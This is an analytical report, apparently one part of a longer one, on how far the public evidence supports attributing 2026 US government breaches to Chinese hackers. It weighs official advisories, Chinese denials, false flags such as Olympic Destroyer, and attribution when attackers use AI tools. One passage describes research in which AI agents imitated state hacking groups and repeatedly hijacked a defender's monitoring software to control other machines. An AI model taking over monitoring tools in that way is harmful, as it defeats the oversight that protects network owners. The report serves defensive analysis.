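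The Justice Department originally listed seven federal bodies "among the victims" of the group, but changed "victims" to "targets" two days later. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports the department's explanation that it had called all the agencies victims, although the affidavit made clear that the hackers had compromised only some of them. That report and the joint advisory together show how far the original list overstated the damage.

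| Body | What the affidavit or advisory records |
|---|---|
| Senate | Scan in March 2026; attempt to get in failed |
| NASA | Attempt failed because NASA had patched the software |
| Federal Reserve | Hackers used an exploit against it in August 2019; the advisory gives no outcome |
| Justice Department | Same as the Federal Reserve |
| Department of Energy | Failed attempt in 2018; intrusions at three national laboratories in September 2024 |
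| National Institutes of Health | Intrusion in September 2024 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Failed attempt in 2020; intrusion at one of its agencies in September 2024 |

The summary of the correction in YAC News says that the hackers breached neither the Senate nor the Federal Reserve. This is right for the Senate but goes slightly too far for the Federal Reserve, because the corrected announcement says only that the bank was a target. The affidavit does not name the bank among the victims of the 2024 intrusions, but that does not establish that the 2019 attack failed.

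The difference between a target and a victim is large. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it is close to routine for state-sponsored hackers to target a federal agency, whereas a breach has consequences for the people whose data the agency holds. The correction changed the account of the damage but not the culprit or the alleged clients. The advisory published alongside the original announcement had already listed the Senate attempt as unsuccessful.

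A careful reader could therefore have caught the mistake on the first day. The advisory also has a smaller mistake that anyone who reads Chinese can still spot, because its table of business partners prints one company's Chinese name beside three different organisations. Mistakes like these are a reason not to treat an official attribution as settled fact. But outsiders could find them only because the government had published documents to compare. In the CIA and ODNI case, there is no affidavit to check the officials' remarks against.

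### The October advisory

On 8 October, ten agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain published their 58-page advisory on the hackers. A second company, Integrity Technology Group, had supplied these hackers with tools. About 40 of the pages contain indicators of compromise.

The long list of signatures adds less independent confirmation than it seems to, because the advisory does not present seven separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. The FBI and its partners say the information came from several FBI investigations. The other governments may have checked it against their own cases, and they accepted some diplomatic risk by signing.

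On the same day, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of two more tools, Microscan for finding weaknesses and FishHub for sending deceptive emails. It alleged in court documents that hackers working for Integrity had operated them, and said the company had contracts with the Chinese government. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, said China "relies on contractor and enabling companies" to extend its hacking.

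The department's announcement calls the hackers "state-sponsored", while the advisory uses the looser "Chinese government-linked". The advisory also defines "the threat actors" to include both Integrity and the hackers it enabled. This is convenient for defenders, who need to block all of them, but makes it harder to tell what the company did from what its customers did.

In an earlier announcement about a network of hijacked devices, the Justice Department described a hacking application labelled "KRLab", one of Integrity's main public brands. The FBI concluded that Integrity was behind intrusions that security firms had attributed to a group called Flax Typhoon, and its investigation supported Microsoft's earlier findings. A brand name in a program is easy to fake, as is the word "artex" in a user agent, but the FBI also had other evidence.

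### What a formal attribution adds

Set beside these two cases, the public attribution of the CIA and ODNI breach is very thin.

| | Nanjing company, August | Integrity, October | CIA and ODNI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named authors | Justice Department, FBI, NSA and CNMF | Ten agencies from seven countries, and the Justice Department | None; unnamed officials spoke to the Times |
| Named culprit | Nanjing Xinjiuwei and its group QTFY | Integrity Technology Group | None beyond "China-affiliated" hackers |
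| Named client or sponsor | Ministry of State Security and PLA | Chinese government | None |
| Published evidence | Affidavit, advisory and indicators | Court documents, advisory and indicators | None from the government; the Times described SpyCloud's research |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the August and October documents cover years of activity, while the CIA breach was only weeks old. CTV News notes that officials are likely to keep their assessments of the damage from the Nanjing company's spying private. An intelligence agency would probably publish even less about a breach of its own system.

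A useful formal statement could be short. ODNI could, for example, write that a named group broke into the system and that ODNI has moderate confidence the group was working for the Ministry of State Security. Readers would then know which level of attribution ODNI meant and how strong it thought the evidence was, and someone would be answerable if the statement turned out to be wrong. At present, if the officials who spoke to the Times change their minds, the public may never find out.

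Official documents also fall short of proof. Courts authorised the seizures in August and October, but judges normally hear only the government's side of such requests, so the allegations did not have to be proved at trial. An indictment gives outsiders more to examine because it accuses specific people of specific acts. In an earlier case, the Justice Department charged seven hackers, and a senior department official presented the indictment as evidence of espionage by the Ministry of State Security. But defendants who stay in China may never contest the charges in court.

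### China's answer

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that his government opposed "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China", according to YAC News. He also called for international rules on AI and cyber security. The embassy had responded to the August announcement by accusing the United States of using cyber security to "smear or discredit China" and of using national security as a pretext for restricting Chinese companies.

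The foreign ministry responded the same way in January, after the Financial Times reported that Chinese hackers had compromised the emails of congressional staff. Reuters' *China against 'political disinformation' about US government email breach* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that China had "always opposed and lawfully combated hacker activities" and was even more opposed to false information spread for political purposes.

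China has sometimes made a more detailed argument. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports that in April 2024 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, disputed the American account of Volt Typhoon. Citing a Chinese report, he said the supposed state hackers were a criminal ransomware group called "Dark Power". He also said that American intelligence agencies and security companies had pieced together false evidence to win larger budgets and government contracts.

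The complaint about evidence is strong in the CIA case. The officials have published nothing that a Chinese expert could examine, so Beijing cannot reasonably be expected to rebut the claim in detail. The August correction also shows that the US government sometimes claims more than its investigators found. The complaint is much weaker against the August and October attributions, which came with indicators, named companies and court documents. Some of that evidence could be wrong, but a general charge of smearing does not explain why the indicators, email accounts and user agents all led to China.

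The accusers' possible motives to exaggerate China's role also deserve some weight. Security firms sell protection against Chinese hackers, and agencies ask Congress for money to fight them. An agency that has lost data may also find it less embarrassing to blame a powerful foreign government than a thief using a free program. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make an accusation false, and the Chinese government has its own motive to deny spying. It would probably issue the same denial whether or not it was responsible, so Liu's statement is very weak evidence either way.

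Beijing's alternative explanation for Volt Typhoon was more useful because it named another culprit, a ransomware gang, and could be tested. It does not fit the later record well. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand payment, whereas researchers found that Volt Typhoon had quietly built a new network and used it for three years. No comparable explanation is available for the CIA breach, and Liu did not offer another suspect in the statement that YAC News quotes.

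### What named US officials have said

President Trump has spoken about the FBI breach and about Chinese spying, but his published remarks do not connect the two. ABC News' *FBI's national crime database targeted in hack, Trump says* (2026) reports that Trump and a law enforcement source both confirmed the hack of the FBI database. Inquisitr's *Trump says suspected FBI database breach is 'not good'* (2026) reports that Trump called the breach "not good" and added that "maybe we'll learn things that we would have never learned otherwise", referring to information on voter fraud and what he called the Russia and Ukraine "hoaxes". In the remarks quoted there, he did not say who the hackers were.

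Raw Story's *Trump's boast comes back to haunt him amid alarming new revelations* (2026) gives the rest of his remark about China and the United States spying on each other: "I think we spy better than they do." His admission that both countries spy makes a Chinese operation easy to believe, but it does not attribute this breach to China.

Raw Story also cites the Daily Mail as saying that Trump was in China when the breaches occurred. If so, any Chinese leaders who had approved the operation risked a scandal during their own summit. A contractor with a standing list of targets would have had no reason to consider the summit's timing. This is very weak evidence against an operation ordered from the top, because the dates of the break-ins are uncertain and spy services do not usually stop work for summits.

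As director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton would be the most natural person to make a formal attribution. His published remarks of 22 November were about the FBI breach and did not name a culprit. Leatherman spoke on the record, and quite specifically, about Chinese contractors, but he did so in October and was discussing Integrity.

No US agency had publicly attributed the three breaches to China by 4 December, according to YAC News, and Constantin was still relying on the unnamed officials two days later. The delay is little evidence of whether the officials are right, because public attribution can take years. US investigators had been following the Nanjing group's infrastructure since 2018, but the Justice Department did not announce its case against the company until 2026.

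## Weighing the evidence together and testing other explanations

The use of ARTEX and the activity on the rented server during Chinese working hours are both weak clues, but weak clues together can make a strong case. How strong depends on how common each clue would be among hackers with no tie to China, and on whether the clues are independent.

### Combining the clues

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the operator is China-linked, and thinks a China-linked operator is twice as likely as any other to use ARTEX. Finding ARTEX then doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If activity during Chinese working hours is 2.8 times as likely when the operator is China-linked, finding it raises the odds to 5.6 to 1, or 85 per cent. On ODNI's scale, the analyst's judgement moves from "roughly even chance" to "likely"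 and then to "very likely".

A sceptic might answer that anyone could get ARTEX by November, and so give its use a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The sceptic allows only 1.5 for the working hours, because offices in North Korea and Cambodia keep nearly the same hours as offices in China. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. That still counts as "likely", but the chance of being wrong is 40 per cent instead of 15. The two analysts disagree only about how often other hackers would leave the same evidence.

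| Starting odds | Ratio for ARTEX | Ratio for working hours | Final odds | Probability | ODNI's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% | very likely |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | likely |
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | likely |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | likely |

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. In the last row, an analyst who initially assumes that one such breach in four is linked to China reaches only a 65 per cent probability of a link in this case, even with the more generous ratios.

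### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios assumes, probably wrongly, that among hackers with no tie to China, those who use ARTEX keep the same hours as those who don't. In the earlier invented time-zone figures, a Chinese office day showed up on 70 per cent of servers run from China, 50 per cent of those run from North Korea or Cambodia and 10 per cent of those run from western Russia. If three-eighths of the other suspects are in North Korea or Cambodia and the rest are in western Russia, the pattern appears on 25 per cent of their servers, which gives a ratio of 70 to 25, or 2.8.

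But Microsoft has seen two North Korean groups and a gang based in Cambodia using ARTEX. Once the analyst knows that the hackers used it, those groups become more likely suspects and the Russians less likely. If only the North Koreans and the Cambodian gang remain, the ratio for working hours falls to 70 divided by 50, or 1.4, which gives the 74 per cent in the third row. The clues overlap because both are partly evidence that the hackers are in East Asia.

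The officials' evidence may overlap in the same way. If the "other forensic details" they cited in December include the use of a DeepSeek model, that detail adds very little to the evidence from ARTEX, because most attackers run the two together.

An analyst can also count the choice of target twice. The obvious reason to start at even odds is that Chinese hackers have attacked US agencies for years, so the starting odds already reflect that the victim was a US agency. Doubling the odds because the target suits China would raise them from 5.6:1 to 11.2:1, a probability of 92 per cent, with no new information. More specific evidence could justify raising the odds further, such as signs that the intruders searched for what American analysts were reading about Chinese shipyards.

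The historical record can overstate past breaches. TechRadar's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* appeared on 28 August 2026, the day the Justice Department changed "victims" to "targets" in its announcement. An analyst who relied on that headline would set the starting odds too high.

### North Korean or criminal hackers

A North Korean group fits both clues in the calculation almost as well as a Chinese one. It might also explain the mix of victims better than a pure spy service does, because the North Korean groups that use ARTEX have a record of both espionage and theft. The same hackers could have wanted an intelligence system for its contents and a farm-payment system for its money. The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody has published a case of North Koreans using ARTEX against a government. Chinese suspects are also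 probably far more numerous, since Western officials describe a vast network of contractors working for China's intelligence services. Korean text in the operator's commands, or malware from an earlier North Korean theft, would distinguish between the two explanations much better than office hours can.

A criminal group would explain the lack of stealth, and police records and farm payments have obvious criminal uses. Criminals would have less reason to break into the intelligence system, because they would struggle to sell a record of what analysts read. The press accounts also mention no ransom demand, sale or boast. After a few weeks, the absence of a demand is only modest evidence against a criminal group, since thieves may take time to look through what they have stolen.

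The risk of targeting security agencies does not necessarily deter criminals. Kapko reported in September that the risks ShinyHunters took in its dispute with the FBI stunned cybercrime experts.

The calculation above would count a Chinese thief towards the attribution. If the analyst asks instead whether the hackers worked for the Chinese state, a Chinese thief becomes one of the alternative explanations, and both ratios shrink because Chinese thieves also use ARTEX and may well work Chinese hours.

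### Different hackers behind the three breaches

Unrelated hackers could have broken into the intelligence system, the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department. That would explain the odd mix of targets and why officials were more certain about the intelligence system than about the other two. It would also mean that one Chinese operation did not have to succeed in so many places at once. Someone else could plausibly have targeted the FBI. ShinyHunters has a grudge against it, though none of the accounts connects that group with the crime database.

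The explanation that separate intruders were responsible fits less well with the single date that Fox News's sources gave for the CIA, ODNI and FBI breaches. Separate intruders would have struck on the same date only by coincidence or through a common cause, such as a newly public software flaw that many hackers rushed to exploit.

The full claim of 4 December is also less likely to be right if the intruders were separate. Suppose officials think it 75 per cent likely that China-linked hackers were behind each breach. If one team carried out all three, the chance that the full claim is right is 75 per cent. If the three cases are independent, it is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, though the chance for the CIA breach alone is still 75 per cent.

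### Another state imitating China

A false flag is evidence that hackers plant to make an intrusion look like someone else's work. It would be easy to plant one here, since a Russian or Iranian service could download ARTEX, connect it to DeepSeek, rent a server and work from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC.

Imitation would explain all the public clues, but it would explain any other clue pointing to China equally well. The probability of imitation therefore depends heavily on how common such operations are. The clues can still make imitation somewhat more likely, because an imitator leaves them on purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst initially thinks a real Chinese operator is 20 times as likely as an imitator. If an imitator would leave this pair of clues three times as often as a real operator would, the odds against imitation fall from 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

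An imitator's motive is less convincing. An imitator benefits if the victim notices the attack and blames the wrong country. Someone who wanted to spoil the November summit between Trump and Xi might have had that aim. But a service that wanted to read the CIA's searches would have preferred to go unnoticed, and it probably would not have chosen a program as noisy as ARTEX just so that another country would be blamed if the attack was discovered.

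### The Olympic Destroyer forgery

The best-known precedent is Olympic Destroyer, malware used in a sabotage attack that was meant to be visible. It disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. The Games' website went down, some spectators could not print their tickets, and reporters lost WiFi.

Several clues pointed to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Talos, the security research arm of the US company Cisco, noted that the malware checked for a file called "evtchk.txt", while Lazarus hackers had used "evtchk.bat" in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh. The malware and Lazarus's code also both destroyed large files by wiping only the first 4,096 bytes. Talos considered the shared wiping method the stronger clue, but said anyone could have copied either detail because both were public.

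Other clues pointed to China. The security firm Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. That tool was based on Mimikatz, an open-source program anyone can download, so the match was much weaker than it looked. ARTEX presents the same problem. Intezer also found a function for making encryption keys that it had seen only in the malware of APT10, another Chinese group. Talos regarded this as a possible slip by the malware's author, but it pointed to the wrong country.

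Analysts at the Russian security firm Kaspersky found that the most persuasive North Korean clue was forged, as they explain on the firm's research blog, Securelist. The clue was a Rich header, a hidden list that Microsoft's programming software puts in each program to record the tools that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which made it look as if the same people had built both.

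The analysts then compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, but the program contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. It also referred to a Windows component that did not yet exist when Visual Studio 6 was in use. The header could not have come from building this program, so someone must have copied it from the Lazarus file.

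A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Its timestamp was 10:42 on the day of the attack, well over an hour after the hackers had struck hotels in Pyeongchang, and its header appeared genuine. Kaspersky's analysts concluded that the hackers had been in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. The analysts had noticed the match with Lazarus by 13 February but held off naming the group because the match "seemed too good to be true".

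Exposing the forgery did not show who was responsible. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still treated attribution as an open question, although the hackers had used two internet services that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had favoured before. According to the South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'* (2018), unnamed US officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, before the closing ceremony that same month, and said it had used North Korean internet addresses as part of its disguise.

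Formal charges took more than two and a half years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced that a grand jury had indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455 on 15 October 2020. It accused two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. An indictment is not a conviction, but the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) also stated with high confidence that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible, and that the hackers had posed as North Koreans and Chinese.

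This precedent is of mixed help in judging the CIA case. Unnamed officials identified the right agency while outside researchers were still sorting through contradictory clues. But they gave far more detail than the officials of December 2026 did. They specified the intelligence service, and the newspaper's account included the suspected unit and the number of computers the hackers could access, as many as 300. Even then, security experts said it was unclear whether that access had caused the disruption at the opening ceremony. One success also doesn't show how often unnamed officials are right.

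Kaspersky's method might not expose an imitator who used ARTEX. Kaspersky could tell the header was forged because it did not match the program that contained it. A Russian hacker running a genuine copy of ARTEX would not have to forge anything in the program, so investigators would have to look for contradictions elsewhere, such as awkward Chinese in the operator's instructions.

### Attribution when attackers share AI tools

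Analysts often identify a group by its usual techniques. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicted that this would become harder if different attackers used the same AI tools, because the people behind an attack would leave fewer traces of their own. AI could also write scripts in another group's style. The paper predicted that other clues would survive, including political motives, money trails and the ownership of the servers that control an attack.

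In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI model could pass for several state hacking groups. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the public profiles of five groups (three Russian, one North Korean and one Chinese). The agents attacked two simulated networks while an AI defender with a 30-minute head start tried to stop them. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed or stalled.

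In the successful attacks, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers conclude that this could plausibly fool an analyst and that AI fundamentally undermines attribution based on techniques. The percentages alone do not prove this, because hacking groups share many techniques. An agent posing as one Russian group might match another group's profile nearly as well. An agent working from a public profile also could not reproduce a group's private malware or old servers. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has some commercial interest in the threat because it supplies its own AI security model to governments.

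The experiment is still a good reason for caution about the Vapor Panda methods listed in the FBI's alert of 13 November, because anyone could now give that list to an AI agent as instructions. An intrusion that resembled Vapor Panda's work would therefore be weaker evidence of Vapor Panda's involvement after the alert than before it.

The agents also shared habits that their disguises did not hide. In eight of the ten successful attacks, they took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control other machines, although none of the profiles described this. Such habits can help investigators recognise an AI system, but not distinguish between the people who use it.

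*Say Shibboleth* (2026) develops this kind of recognition further. It uses AI agents' responses to traps to identify both the language model and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The evidence includes the model's characteristic way of writing, which the paper calls its "accent", and how the harness handles slow commands and simultaneous tasks. If investigators could do the same in all three government breaches, they might learn whether the hackers had used the same unusual combination of model and harness. A match would strengthen the case for a single campaign, but it would not identify the hackers. The timing tests need a live agent to respond, however, so they would be little use on the logs of an intrusion that had ended.

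Investigators usually need records from outside the victim's network to trace an agent to its user. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an intrusion that year into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible for the agent. The connection emerged only when the two companies combined their separate investigations. If the CIA's intruders used DeepSeek, US investigators might not get that kind of cooperation.

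Techniques can mislead investigators even when no attacker is imitating another. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, studied a 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government that investigators had already attributed to GRU Unit 29155. They found strong evidence for that unit, but also indicators that overlapped with those of Unit 74455, the GRU unit behind Olympic Destroyer. An analyst who chose the wrong unit would still have named the right sponsor. The same could happen in the CIA case if investigators confused two Chinese groups that worked for the same ministry. ChatGPT helped the researchers identify the correct unit, particularly when they gave it extra intelligence, but they already knew the accepted answer, so this was an easier test than a new case would be.

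### Evidence that officials may be withholding

US officials may have much better evidence than anything in the press. An intelligence agency might have intercepted the hackers' messages or have a source inside a Chinese contractor. Talos noted in 2018 that organisations with such evidence may be the least likely to share it, because publication could reveal how they collect intelligence. Chinese officials could then stop using the intercepted channel or look for the informant. The absence of published proof is therefore only weak evidence that US officials have none.

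Officials can publish technical indicators while keeping other details secret, as the FBI and its partners did in October. They could do the same for the CIA breach once the investigation no longer depends on hiding its findings from the hackers.

Until then, readers cannot quantify the strength of the hidden evidence, because officials could honestly describe both strong and weak evidence as intelligence pointing to China. An intercepted order to break into the system might be 100 times as likely if the hackers were China-linked as if they were not, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to 99 per cent. A second-hand rumour from an informant might be only 1.5 times as likely, which would raise it to 60 per cent.

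A reader can still treat the officials' confidence as evidence, since people who have seen the logs probably know more than people who have not. But raising the estimate again because of ARTEX or the choice of targets would count them twice, because the officials had already used both to reach their conclusion.
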